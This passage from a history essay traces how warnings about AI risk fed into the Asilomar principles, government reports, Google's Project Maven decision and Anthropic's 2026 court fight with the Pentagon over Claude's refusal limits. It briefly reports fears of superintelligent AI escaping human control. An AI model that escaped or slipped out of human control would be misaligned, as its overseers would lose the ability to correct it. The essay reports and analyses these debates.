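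This defence has some force, but every company that accepts Altman's premise also makes it more accurate. In his e-mail, he proposed hiring many of the world's fifty best researchers, and on the eve of the announcement he expected DeepMind to make "massive counteroffers" to keep them away. Google would have continued without OpenAI, and a rival such as Facebook might have filled the gap. There is strong evidence that fear led people to found these companies, because the founders wrote about it at the time. It is less certain, but still likely, that powerful AI arrived sooner as a result, since ChatGPT pushed OpenAI's competitors to release their own chatbots.

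### Principles and government reports

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second private meeting at Asilomar, where Horvitz's panel had met eight years earlier. More than a hundred people took part, and they kept only principles that at least 90 per cent of them supported. The resulting 23 Asilomar AI Principles include planning for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Nearly 1,800 AI and robotics researchers signed them, as did Musk and Hawking.

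The Asilomar AI Principles were directly linked to the fear, since the Future of Life Institute, which organized the conference that produced them, existed to reduce such risks. But the principles had no means of enforcement. Under one of them, teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Hassabis, Sutskever and Musk all signed the principles, and a year later Musk told OpenAI that it was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". In 2018 the California legislature passed a resolution supporting the principles, but it did not oblige anyone to follow them.

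Governments had begun to publish their own reports by then. In October 2016 the White House issued *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which mentions the fear, recently raised by influential industry leaders, that superintelligent machines could escape human control. The report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". It argued that the best way to prepare was to address the safety, security and privacy problems that AI already caused, and to fund longer-term research. It was more definite about weapons, recommending that the government complete a single policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous systems.

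The warnings had therefore reached the White House, and officials had decided not to base policy on them. Officials can cite a warning in order to set it aside, which matters for Galanos's claim that prominent commentators influenced policy documents.

British parliamentarians reacted similarly. In the same month as the White House report, a House of Commons committee said it was too soon to regulate the whole field, but that scrutiny of its ethical and legal effects should begin at once. It recommended a standing commission on AI. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee considered the prospect of superintelligent machines and judged that the real risks were "far more mundane". It blamed popular culture and the media for giving people the wrong picture of AI.

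The Lords took weapons more seriously. They proposed that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. They also criticised the British government for defining an autonomous weapon as one that can understand "higher-level intent". Hardly any machine could meet that definition, so Britain could oppose autonomous weapons without giving anything up. The committee asked the government to bring its definition into line with other countries'.

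In August 2018 the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. This came after the warnings about AI, but the main purpose was to help the country keep its lead over rivals such as China. The commission's members included Eric Horvitz, and its vice-chair was Robert Work, who had promoted autonomy at the Pentagon. In 2021 it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it doubted that Russia and China would comply. But it wanted only humans to be able to order the use of nuclear weapons.

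### Google and Project Maven

Employee pressure on companies could move faster than treaty negotiations. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone video. Human analysts then studied the results, so the software was not an autonomous weapon. Google's involvement became public in March 2018, and within weeks more than 3,000 of its employees had signed a letter asking the company to withdraw.

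Public fear of AI played a part. The letter warned that Google was already struggling to keep people's trust amid "growing fears of biased and weaponized AI". In September 2017 Fei-Fei Li, chief AI scientist of Google's cloud business, had urged colleagues to avoid any mention of AI when they announced the contract, because weaponised AI was a sensitive topic. But many employees objected to any military work, and the long argument over drone strikes gave them a reason unrelated to autonomous weapons.

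In June 2018 Google said it would not renew its Project Maven contract and published AI principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It kept the right to work with armed forces in other ways. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

Google dropped the promise in February 2025. Hassabis, who had once said that he sold DeepMind only on condition that nobody used its technology for military purposes, explained the decision in a post he wrote with his colleague James Manyika. They cited the global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. The pledge had lasted less than seven years, which suggests that the staff protest changed Google's policy only for as long as the company thought it could accept the restriction.

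### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a company, rather than its employees, refused military work. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under rules written for the government, and that September it asked for the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

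On 27 February 2026 President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In early March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon ordered its departments to remove Claude within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use Claude for Pentagon work. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic has said this cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

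Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one of them. The judge found that the law behind it, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", did not apply to a supplier openly enforcing the terms of its contract. The judge also found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech.

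The other law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" how a product works. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but the judges held that the law applies to a supplier's actions regardless of its motives.

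On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court does not appear to have decided by early December. For now, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude.

The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons used "loss of control" to mean an unauthorised person taking over a weapon. Its later argument against Anthropic was similar. The Pentagon feared that the company might stop Claude from doing something the military needed, while Anthropic feared what the military might do with an AI that always obeyed.

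The connection with the older campaign is plausible but not documented. Anthropic's limit on weapons covered much the same ones that researchers had wanted to ban in 2015, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the Asilomar principle against an arms race in them. But the company could have reached its position from its own knowledge of how often its models fail, and its limit on surveillance has a different history. The designation has a more direct link to Anthropic's public warnings, at least by the company's account. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation was "retaliation for Anthropic's speech about AI safety", but the court rejected that argument.

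### From commentators to company heads

Amodei's career shows how the people giving the warnings changed. In 2015, as a technical adviser, he helped Open Philanthropy review applications for Musk's grants. He later joined OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. On 12 September 2026 he wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman promised to adopt one of his proposals, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis called the direction correct, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

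All four now lead companies or laboratories that build the technology. Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and Hassabis was already running the laboratory when Musk first spoke about the danger, so neither was ever a complete outsider. But in 2014 the best-known person giving the warning was a physicist with no commercial interest in AI. Sceptics complained then that such people did not know enough about AI, but the usual complaint about those who give the warning now is that they have too much to gain.

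In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulations that suited it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged the company's leaders sincere. Their record supports him, since several of them worked on AI safety before there was much money in it, and Anthropic gave up a large customer rather than drop its two restrictions. But people can still benefit from warnings they sincerely believe. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that both companies were warning of catastrophe while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that their warnings helped them set the terms of their own oversight.

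Some of the institute's founders now oppose the companies that grew up around them. In November 2026 Max Tegmark, who had organised the letters and distributed Musk's money, signed a statement that Anthropic warns of AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first", as The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, instead criticised the renewed talk of existential risk, telling the Associated Press that it was drawing attention away from military systems that already use AI to kill people.
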